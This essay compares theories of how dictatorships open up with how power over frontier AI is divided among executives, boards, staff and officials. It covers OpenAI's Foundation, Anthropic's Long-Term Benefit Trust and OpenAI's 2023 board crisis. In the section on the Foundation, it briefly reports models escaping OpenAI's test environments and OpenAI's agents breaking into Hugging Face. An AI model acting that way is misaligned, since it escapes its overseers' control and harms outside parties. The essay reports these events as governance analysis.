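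Not all of these transitions led to shared power, either. A later review, *Democratization During the Third Wave* (Haggard and Kaufman 2016), compared the two lists and found that only about 55 percent of the transitions on one also appeared on the other. Of 65 transitions on the first list, 21 fell short of the second list's threshold for democracy. Many such governments held elections and tolerated an opposition, but within limits the rulers set and could tighten.

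Ruth Berins Collier, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that scholars had left out the role of workers. In *Paths Toward Democracy* (1999), and in earlier work with James Mahoney on South America and Southern Europe, she argued that strikes and union protests had often disrupted rulers' plans for a controlled opening. In her view, labor helped create the divisions that other scholars treated as the starting point, rather than just joining in once softliners had made it safe, and it kept up the pressure for full elections. Geddes accepts that protest may have taken democratization further and faster than rulers intended, but she maintains that in most of Latin America protest grew only after liberalization had begun.

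Argentina gives some support to both. Its unions had been divided over whether to negotiate with the junta, but they turned to mass opposition during the economic crisis of 1981. General Leopoldo Galtieri, a hardliner, then took over. In April 1982 he seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, partly to ease tension between hardliners and softliners in the armed forces. Britain won the war in June, protests resumed, and the navy and air force left the junta. The army then negotiated the elections of October 1983. Haggard and colleagues credit the labor movement with widening the split and eventually forcing the government's collapse. Treisman emphasizes Galtieri's belief that Britain would not fight. Geddes would also predict that officers would abandon a government that was dividing the armed forces. These explanations are compatible, and it is hard to say how much each factor contributed.

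### Chile in 1988

Pinochet's 1980 constitution required a plebiscite eight years later, in which voters would accept or reject a single candidate for president. Unions and opposition parties had mounted huge protests during the economic crisis of 1982 and 1983, but repression wore them down. After a failed attempt on Pinochet's life in 1986 and the crackdown that followed, the opposition turned to registering voters for the plebiscite. Pinochet was sure he would win. His advisers had watched a fraudulent election disgrace Ferdinand Marcos, the president of the Philippines, and decided that their best protection was to make fraud impossible.

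On October 5, 1988, about 55 percent of voters rejected Pinochet. That night the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told reporters that the opposition seemed to have won, before the government had admitted it. Other members of the junta later said that Pinochet asked them for a state of emergency. They refused, and Treisman reports that they blamed him for the crisis. He could not simply overrule them, because the junta made laws by unanimous vote and each commander had the support of his own service.

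The commanders had reasons to refuse to set the vote aside even if they did not want democracy. Doing so would have meant repressing a majority of voters for the sake of one man and breaching a constitution that protected their own position. They also gave up less than the result suggested. In 1989 the opposition accepted a revised constitution that preserved many privileges for the armed forces and the right-wing parties, and Pinochet remained head of the army until 1998. The commanders' refusal mattered a great deal, but it came after voters had decided the question. If the same men had split in 1985, there would have been no such result to defend.

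### Poland and China in 1989

General Wojciech Jaruzelski, who led Poland's Communist Party, imposed martial law in 1981 to crush Solidarity, the independent trade union. The union survived underground and resurfaced during the strikes of 1988. By then the economy was failing and the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev was unlikely to send troops. Reformers in the party hoped that Solidarity would share the blame for painful economic measures if it held some seats in parliament. Many of their colleagues objected, and in January 1989 Jaruzelski and several ministers threatened to resign unless the party's Central Committee accepted talks with Solidarity.

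The deal they reached that spring reserved about two-thirds of the lower house for the Communists and their allies, and opened the rest, along with a new senate, to free competition. Over two rounds of voting, on June 4 and June 18, Solidarity won every lower-house seat it could contest and 99 of the 100 senate seats. The reserved seats should have kept the Communists in charge, but two small parties that had always obeyed them changed sides, and in August parliament chose Tadeusz Mazowiecki, a Solidarity adviser, as prime minister. The concession the reformers had planned could not have led to a change of government without a partner that had millions of supporters and leaders able to negotiate for them.

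Chinese troops cleared the area around Tiananmen Square on the night before the first round of Poland's election. Students had begun gathering there in April, and the party leadership disagreed about how to respond. Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary, said in a speech on May 4 that the students did not oppose the system and that the party should answer them through dialogue and law. The premier, Li Peng, wanted to suppress the movement. On May 17 Deng Xiaoping, who chaired the party's military commission, decided to impose martial law, and Zhao refused to carry it out. Two days later Zhao visited the students in the square and told them he had come too late. The party dismissed him in June, and he lived under house arrest until his death in 2005.

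Zhao held the highest post in the party, but the army answered to Deng. One general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops into Beijing. The army replaced and imprisoned him, and other units went in. The students could gather large crowds, but they had no single organization that could make a deal with Zhao and persuade everyone to keep it. Party officials waited to see who would win, much as Geddes describes.

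China appears in neither Treisman's data nor Haggard and Kaufman's, which cover only regimes that changed. Both datasets therefore include Jaruzelski's threat to resign, which worked, but not Zhao's refusal.

### Do splits cause transitions or reflect them?

Treisman found that historians mention popular mobilization before 75 to 84 percent of democratizations. In Bangladesh in 1990, students, workers, civil servants and business owners had filled the streets of Dhaka before senior officers withdrew their support from General Hussain Muhammad Ershad. The split determined when he fell, but the officers probably would not have deserted him without the protests.

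But rulers sometimes open up without any such push. The ruling party of Cape Verde, a group of islands off West Africa, ended its own monopoly on power in 1990. Haggard and colleagues found no organized opposition inside the country at the time. The party wanted to appeal to foreign donors and expected to win the first free election, but it lost.

Even when the order of events is clear, it does not show whether the split caused the protests or the protests caused the split. Rulers may divide because they expect protests, and protesters may take to the streets because they have heard that the rulers are divided. In many cases the evidence supports only the claim that pressure made repression riskier and insiders disagreed about whether to go ahead with it anyway. Such a split is still a cause, because a united leadership might have gone ahead, as China's did once it had removed Zhao. But outsiders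 who wait for a split before they organize may be waiting for something that their own organizing would help produce.

### Can anyone name the softliners in advance?

The claim that transitions begin with softliners risks being true by definition. If historians call someone a softliner because he bargained, they will find softliners wherever rulers bargained. The label is useful only if it can apply before anyone knows the result.

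Insiders have a poor record of judging the leaders they choose, even with personnel files and years of acquaintance. The Soviet leadership promoted Gorbachev to save the system. His colleague Vitaly Vorotnikov later wrote, "Alas, we realized what was happening far too late." In Indonesia, Suharto chose B. J. Habibie, who had shown little fondness for liberal democracy, and Habibie's reforms then weakened the old guard. Insiders can also underestimate how autocratic a leader will be. Geddes recounts that Pinochet's fellow officers thought him a safe choice to lead a collective junta because he seemed respectful of rules and had no charisma.

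O'Donnell and Schmitter's advice to judge people by what they do is of limited help. An observer in May 1989 could tell that Zhao had broken with Deng, because he had refused an order despite the serious consequences for himself. Jaruzelski's colleagues could also see his threat to resign before the talks began. Observers could learn from these acts that a split existed, but not who would win or what the winner would do. In the 1980s Zhao wanted the party to govern more openly while staying in power, and he came to favor parliamentary democracy only later. If he had won in 1989, he would most likely have made concessions. In Chile, almost nobody would have identified the junta's commanders as softliners a year before the plebiscite, when they had not yet faced the decision that made them important.

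### When a split is likely to matter

The best-supported condition for a split to open a transition is that the dissenters could cope with losing office. The evidence comes from Geddes's comparison of many regimes. This condition explains why military officers, who have careers to go back to, give up power more readily than party officials or a dictator's friends. It also means the insiders with the most to fear from a change are the least likely to start one, whatever they think in private.

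Dissenters also seem to need something that the ruler can't take away. The Chilean commanders had their own forces and a vote that Pinochet needed, whereas Zhao had a title that Deng could take away. These are only two cases, but they fit the wider finding that divided armies bring regimes down more often than divided parties do. A scheduled event such as a plebiscite also helps, because everyone has to take a position at the same time and the meaning of a refusal is obvious.

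A transition does not always require an organized opposition, as Cape Verde shows. But when rulers intend only a concession, an organized opposition can push them further than they meant to go, as Solidarity did in Poland and unions helped do in Argentina. Transitions depend even more on rulers losing the means or the will to repress, whether through defeat in war, economic collapse or the loss of a foreign protector.

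None of this guarantees that the bargain will last. Geddes found little sign that pacts made democracy more likely, or that amnesties had much effect in the long run. South Korea punished its former military rulers more severely than most countries, although observers had thought its army among the most successful in government. The arrangements that survived were those that many people wanted to keep. She judged that even Pinochet's elaborate protections depended on about a third of Chilean voters continuing to support conservative parties.

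## Who would be the softliners and hardliners in control of frontier AI?

Chile's military commanders could refuse Pinochet in 1988 because each had a vote Pinochet needed and the support of his own service. Their counterparts in AI would be the people who can block decisions, whatever they believe. A researcher may fear a new model more than anyone else in the company and still have no say over its release.

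### What can each group do?

Safety staff have the fewest formal powers. They test models, report problems and recommend delays, but others usually make the decisions. They can also refuse work, resign, or disclose what they know to directors, officials or the press. If one engineer refuses a task, a manager can reassign it, but a whole team's refusal can delay a release. Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that scarce skills and the ease of changing jobs give AI researchers and engineers influence. One of the paper's examples is the Google employees who pressed the company in 2018 to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program.

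Staff can sometimes persuade a senior executive to change course. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who favor stricter AI regulation. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that by October 2026 he was withdrawing his support after a backlash. Lovely (2026) credited employees in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*. The withdrawal was only a concession, since nothing prevents Brockman from donating again.

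Executives can stop training, cancel a release and reverse either decision. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of a new Astra model that the company said "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). Directors can dismiss the chief executive, but they depend on executives for information and on employees to carry on the work afterwards.

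Officials can press a company to hold back a model or sue the company. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). In September Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from advancing its frontier models (Wheatley, 2026, *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models*).

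| In a dictatorship | Nearest counterpart in frontier AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers | Executives, directors and officials | They can lawfully check one another |
| Armed forces | Researchers and engineers | They can withhold work but cannot use force |
| Moderates | Campaigners and legislators who would let development continue under outside checks | They already have courts and elections |
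| Radicals | People who want frontier development to stop | A company cannot jail them |
| Pact | A legal agreement that gives outsiders a veto | A court can enforce it |

### What can OpenAI's foundation board do?

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which controlled its business directly until October 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a for-profit company, OpenAI Group. Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that had opposed OpenAI's first plan for this change, wrote in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the plan would have left the nonprofit with only the powers of a minority shareholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained stronger terms in return for not objecting.

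Those terms appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). A special class of shares, Class N, gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The Foundation must also approve any change to the company's mission and any sale of its material assets. Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation would keep control of the board even if it sold its 26 percent financial stake.

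The memorandum gives the Foundation no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, so the Foundation would have to replace company directors until the board was willing to do so. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, although Not For Private Gain notes that the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

The Foundation has more direct power over releases. Its Safety and Security Committee effectively has the right to approve the company's safety and security decisions, and it can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. Delaware News (2025) listed the same restriction among Delaware's conditions.

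In court testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, said that it had formally requested model delays twice and had met no pushback. But the group found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. It also could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

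A halt by the committee would bind the chief executive, so this is power-sharing between him and the committee. He could still ask the Foundation's board to change the committee's authority. The board would have to notify California's attorney general before any material change, and the attorney general could go to court, but the memorandum does not give him an explicit veto. The Foundation's board can even give up its Class N shares. The memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing.

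Much therefore depends on who sits on the Foundation's board. Nine of its 11 members are also directors of the company, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined in September. OpenAI's *Our structure* presents the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", but it also weakens the board's veto, because most members would be using it to restrain a company they help to run.

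### What can Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust do?

In 2023, Anthropic gave an outside body the power to elect and remove some of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who hold this power through a special class of shares, Class T. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) sets out the original schedule, under which the trustees would elect one of five directors at first and later three, a majority.

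When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, its proposed structure kept the Trust's right to elect most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). It also gave the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. They hold those votes through a single Class F share owned by a company called Founder LLC (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Public investors get one vote per share and cannot outvote them.

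The Trust has no veto over releases like the one OpenAI's committee has. Anthropic describes the Trust's work as choosing directors and advising the board and the company's leaders. To stop a model or remove Dario Amodei, the chief executive, the trustees would need directors willing to do it. If the directors they had elected refused, the trustees could replace them, but a model might be in use by then. However, the trustees are separate from the board they help to choose, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors would be overseeing themselves.

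The Trust may also be easier to override than it looks. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the public offering, pointed out a rule that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that rule still applies, stockholders might be able to overrule the trustees even if a hostile chief executive could not lawfully outlast them. That would depend on how many votes the rule requires and whether the founders' special share counts toward them.

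### Who wants restraint, and who wants to share control?

On November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits were meant to preserve humanity's control over its future. They could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

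They did not propose a level for the first limit. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they also did not specify who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not. Those details would determine whether anyone outside the companies gained a share of control, as an agency that could block a model would. Altman has supported something closer to such an agency. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in a joint post for an international body that could slow frontier development.

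The November proposal relies on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki had put this measure forward eight days earlier. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is about ten, and a better model scores lower. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's results and argued that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the disadvantage of showing competitors where the company stood.

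Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's article on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's equivalent figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three problems with basing a limit on the measure in Pachocki's article. It misses much of what makes models capable, developers could game it, and it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A company that had reached its limit could keep using reinforcement learning to make a model more capable without affecting its score.

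Kaplan and Pachocki disagree about what to measure, which leaves open who should decide. In Kaplan's summary of the idea, companies would adopt common limits, and each would commit not to cross them until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A company could abandon its commitment even if all its rivals kept theirs.

Amodei has moved further toward sharing control, since he has proposed a law that he could not repeal if Congress passed it. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then outlined the law, which would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside AI companies. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible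 and undesirable. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he adds that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect companies from liability.

Anthropic's own measures are easier to undo. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company has delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) compares this in *AI* with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so the announcement is weak evidence that its leaders would accept a serious loss for caution.

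| Restraint | Who could lift it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic |
| Common limits, as Kaplan summarizes Pachocki's idea | Each company, for itself |
| Altman and Brockman's agreed limits | Not specified |
| A halt by OpenAI's safety committee | The committee, or a Foundation board that changed its authority |
| Amodei's proposed law | Legislators, or a court that struck it down |

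In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of technology executives' manifestos, asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. This is a good reason to distrust voluntary limits, which may suit the leading company. It is a weaker reason to distrust a law, as long as companies don't write the law to suit themselves.

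Caution and openness can also conflict. A company that lets anyone download its model gives up much of its control without slowing development, and outsiders gain no right to stop its next release.

### Do events make softliners?

Pachocki seems to have become a softliner. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Pachocki resigned in support of him and returned when Altman did. But in 2026 he signed a petition asking the US government to support an international way of slowing AI development.

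The Hugging Face attack came shortly before the petition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later said that developers might have to slow down so that society could prepare. This fits O'Donnell and Schmitter's description of softliners as converts.

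But Pachocki's two acts concerned different issues. The 2023 dispute was over who should run OpenAI, and he sided with Altman, the chief executive, against directors who had the legal authority to remove Altman. The 2026 petition was about how fast AI should develop. Pachocki may have believed all along that AI needed limits and that Altman was the right person to apply them.

Resigning was also much riskier than signing the petition. When he resigned, he gave up his job without knowing whether he would get it back. The petition's signers had less to fear, because OpenAI had helped to shape its wording and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it. Przeworski's model of insiders would predict more signatures in these conditions even if nobody's opinion had changed.

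He and Altman jointly called for an international body, which is better evidence that he would accept shared control. A harder test would come if such a body, or the Foundation's safety committee, blocked a model that Altman wanted to release. Brockman's position is even harder to judge. He proposed limits on superintelligence about two months after reports that he was withdrawing from a campaign against regulation, and either the breach or pressure from his own staff could have prompted him.

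### Is a company enough like a regime?

The theory can apply to a closed group that controls something outsiders need and cannot easily take, even if that group runs a company rather than a state. The most obvious objection is that a dictatorship, unlike a company, rules people who never agreed to it and can imprison those who resist. Reis draws on research in international political economy to argue that AI companies have power that resembles state authority, and that governments often prefer to rely on powerful companies rather than constrain them. The paper does not discuss softliners or democratization, so it supports only the claim that these companies have political power.

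The absence of force matters more for the bargain, because in Przeworski's four-player game the bargain depends partly on fear of a coup. At an AI company, the nearest equivalent to a coup threat is a competitor that refuses to slow down. That threat gives executives a reason to seek industry-wide rules, but also an excuse to postpone sharing control until everyone else agrees.

Staff can also leave for a competitor, which few of a dictator's officials can do. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between dissatisfied members leaving an organization, which he called exit, and protesting from within, which he called voice. Easy exit should make voice safer because staff who protest have somewhere else to go, much as Geddes's officers could return to the barracks, but it can also leave a company with fewer critics.

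Amodei describes how exit can carry a message. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. They can drop it again when hiring gets easier. People who leave can also return. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and came back in 2026 with a seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, according to the Foundation. He owes his formal power both to OpenAI, which chose him, and to the 2025 agreement, which required the place he filled.

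A third difference is that companies answer to courts and owners. California has sued both OpenAI Group and the Foundation over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI endangered the public. Owners are a weaker check at Anthropic, where the founders hold a majority of the general votes. Owners who want faster growth may also oppose restraint.

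This objection seriously weakens the comparison, because O'Donnell and Schmitter's case for the importance of splits assumes a regime that can repress its opponents, and a company cannot repress an attorney general. The 2025 conditions on OpenAI gave the Foundation's committee a legal veto over releases, and they do not appear to have depended on a split among OpenAI's leaders. The company wanted to restructure, and the attorneys general could make that difficult. Outsiders who control something a company needs may be able to win concessions without waiting for a softliner to emerge inside it.

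The last objection, that most employees of an AI company do not rule anyone, is correct. Most safety staff are therefore not softliners in the original sense, even if they favor outside oversight. In Przeworski's terms they are closer to the allies a softliner might seek, because an executive or director who wants to share control would need people to supply evidence and refuse orders. But they are unusual allies, because many own shares in the company and they work for the people they would have to oppose.

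## Why could OpenAI's board not keep Sam Altman out in 2023?

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. The directors had acted within their rights, since the nonprofit still controlled the business directly in 2023 and a majority of its directors could dismiss the chief executive or remove a fellow director without warning. They reversed the decision after nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit, without any order from a court or regulator.

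Most of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders, in which lawyers for both sides questioned the main figures in the crisis under oath. Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018, accused the defendants of abandoning their charitable mission. The jury decided Musk v. Altman on May 18, 2026, but only on the ground that Musk had sued after the statute of limitations expired. It made no finding on whether Altman had misled his board. Many of the witnesses also had interests of their own. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist who helped organize the dismissal, owned about $7 billion of OpenAI shares when he testified, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Both he and Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, had founded competing companies.

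### The case against Altman

Murati's complaints about Altman went back at least to September 2022, when she wrote a list of them that was apparently sent to him. She objected that "constant panic" over projects and people was causing chaos, and asked him to raise problems with her directly (Field, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, 2026). She testified that her main concern was that he told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

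Mira Murati testified, for example, that Altman falsely told her the legal department had exempted a new model from review by the deployment safety board, an internal group that checked models before release (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). When she asked Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, his account did not match Altman's, so she sent the model through the review to be safe.

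Some directors had grievances too. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were the independent directors, who did not work for the company. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) excerpts testimony in which McCauley confirmed six incidents that had contributed to the dismissal. Four involved releases or safety reviews: Altman's claim about the legal department, his assurance that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, a test of GPT-4 in India without a safety review, and the release of ChatGPT, which he had not told the directors about beforehand. The fifth was his slowness in adding an AI safety expert to the board. The sixth was personal, as Altman had claimed that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, which McCauley denied.

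The search for a safety expert had gone on for months. The directors considered four researchers, including Paul Christiano, but Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people with a commercial startup background and contributed to the deadlock. The directors also learned that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund, which he had not told them. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Altman said he had held the position temporarily for tax reasons and had never received any money from the fund.

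Sutskever brought the executives' complaints to the directors. Toner described his approach to her as the starting point, according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but he testified in October 2025 that it had not been feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). Then three directors resigned, leaving Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Sutskever and the three independents. Sutskever and the independents had four of the six votes, the smallest possible majority. That majority might not have lasted, because the board was looking for new members. If two people friendly to Altman had joined, those four would have been only half the board.

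After some discussion, the independent directors asked Sutskever for screenshots to support what he had told them. He wrote a memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo to the independent directors by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

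The secrecy limited how well the memo was checked. Sutskever did not speak to Kwon or to several other people whose experiences it described, and he did not recall discussing with the other directors whether to interview them. By 2025 he thought secondhand knowledge should have led to further investigation.

Published accounts differ on the memo's length. The lawyers who questioned Sutskever said it was 52 pages, and he agreed. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that he and others had compiled a dossier of about 70 pages. The figures probably describe different sets of documents. The 52-page exhibit is only the memo about Altman. The longer figure may include a separate memo about Brockman that Sutskever also sent the directors, or material that other people collected.

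### Five days in November

On November 16, the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman on a video call at about noon the next day, and shortly afterward published a statement saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Altman testified that they refused to explain further and that he warned them a blog post announcing the decision would throw the company into chaos.

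The directors also removed Brockman from the board. He resigned from the company within hours, and so did Jakub Pachocki and two other researchers. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no say in the decision. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he did not know about it beforehand, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would go against its mission. As Sutskever remembered the meeting, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. He thought she could be right in extreme circumstances, but not in these. Her reply made some sense for a director of a charity, whose duty was to the mission and not to the business, but it was alarming to employees whose jobs and savings depended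 on the business.

That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. He was "very unhappy" about the idea and remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. Field and Lopatto (2026) report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* that Toner called it an option worth considering among difficult ones. Anthropic's leaders raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

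On Sunday, Altman came to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate. Murati, who was supposed to replace him, wanted to rehire him. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. In the 14 hours around this decision, Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages. She told him that the directors had told her why they thought he could not be chief executive, and that she hoped Nadella could help undo the decision. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, who would lead a new AI group, and to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

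On Monday, employees sent the directors a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the board resigned. Murati signed it first. By the end of the day, 747 of about 770 employees (97 percent) had signed. Other accounts give 745 or, in Field's article, more than 750, probably because people counted at different times while the list was still growing.

Sutskever was among those who signed, and he apologized publicly for his part in the board's actions. Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that the board now seemed close to resigning. Sutskever later said he changed sides because the company would otherwise have been destroyed (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). He did so without deciding that the memo was wrong, and when he testified in May 2026, he still held that Altman had shown a pattern of lying.

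Altman announced his return in a post late on Tuesday, November 21, San Francisco time. *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023) reproduces the post. It was already November 22 on the East Coast, so accounts of the crisis give both dates.

### Why did nearly everyone sign?

Employees could sign the letter without trusting Altman. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against him and Sutskever had written it up, yet both signed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Other employees clearly wanted Altman himself back. Hundreds joined a public campaign for his return, posting hearts and the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people."

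His supporters also gave their version of events first. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees about "an evil coup," according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The directors' public statement did not explain what Altman had concealed, and they never gave even Nadella a specific reason. Murati could have told the staff more, but Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the dismissal. The employees' letter complained about the process, including the decision to replace Murati after two days.

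Employees also had a lot of money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation of OpenAI, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. In a text exchange that Heath describes, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying employees for their equity if they moved to Microsoft would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. For about 770 people, $25 billion is an average of more than $30 million each, though a few large holdings probably account for much of it. Thrive's purchase went ahead after Altman returned.

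Sutskever denied that money had motivated him, and his behavior gives that some support. He voted to dismiss Altman even though doing so put his roughly $4 billion in vested shares at risk. For most employees, saving the company also meant saving their shares, so their signatures cannot show which they cared about more.

But the share sale had been in doubt since Friday, and the letter didn't come until Monday. In between, the directors chose Shear over Altman, and Microsoft offered everyone a job. The offer made signing much safer, because people who left would still have work, probably with the same colleagues. In the tipping model, this would lower almost everyone's threshold at once. The offer also made the threat to leave more believable. Without it, the directors might reasonably have expected many signers to stay.

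Fear of retaliation is harder to measure. Toner said in May 2024 that many employees had feared what would happen to them if they did not support Altman. By Monday night only about 23 people had not signed, so holdouts would have been easy to notice if colleagues could see the list. Fear may therefore have influenced the last hundred people who signed more than the first hundred.

The board's silence probably mattered most. Employees had a financial reason to want OpenAI to survive, but not necessarily to want Altman back. If the directors had explained the firing and chosen a successor the staff trusted, employees could have protected their shares by staying. The directors did neither, and by Monday Altman's return looked like the only way to keep the company together, so even critics like Campbell had a reason to sign the employees' letter.

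### What did Altman give up?

Microsoft advised Altman as he negotiated his return. GeekWire describes a text thread from November 21 in which he, Nadella and two other Microsoft executives discussed who should sit on the new board. According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, the Microsoft group considered 14 people. Nadella acknowledged in court that he objected to two of them because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. When a lawyer asked why none of the people he suggested had a safety background, he replied that he had not thought safety was the problem. He also testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions.

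That evening Altman proposed a board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, who would stay on from the old board. Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director. He called the terms "bullshit" and asked the Microsoft executives whether they could accept them. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Summers was too unpredictable.

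The final deal also kept Brockman off the board and required an investigation into Altman's conduct. In return, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. This resembled a pact, with the investigation and the exclusions from the board serving as guarantees for the departing directors. But the directors could not enforce those guarantees after they left, so they depended on the new board, whose members Altman had approved.

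McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial. Altman had proposed Taylor as a director before the crisis, and she remembered Taylor telling D'Angelo that he had known Altman for a long time and had many connections to him. Sutskever, however, had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers. The text messages suggest that Altman accepted Summers reluctantly, so he did not get exactly the board he wanted.

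| Term of the settlement | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo form the new board | Taylor and D'Angelo were still directors in May 2026; Summers resigned in November 2025 |
| Altman has no board seat | He rejoined the board in March 2024 |
| Brockman has no board seat | He was still not a director of the Foundation in May 2026 |
| Outside lawyers investigate Altman's conduct | They finished by March 2024 but released no written report |

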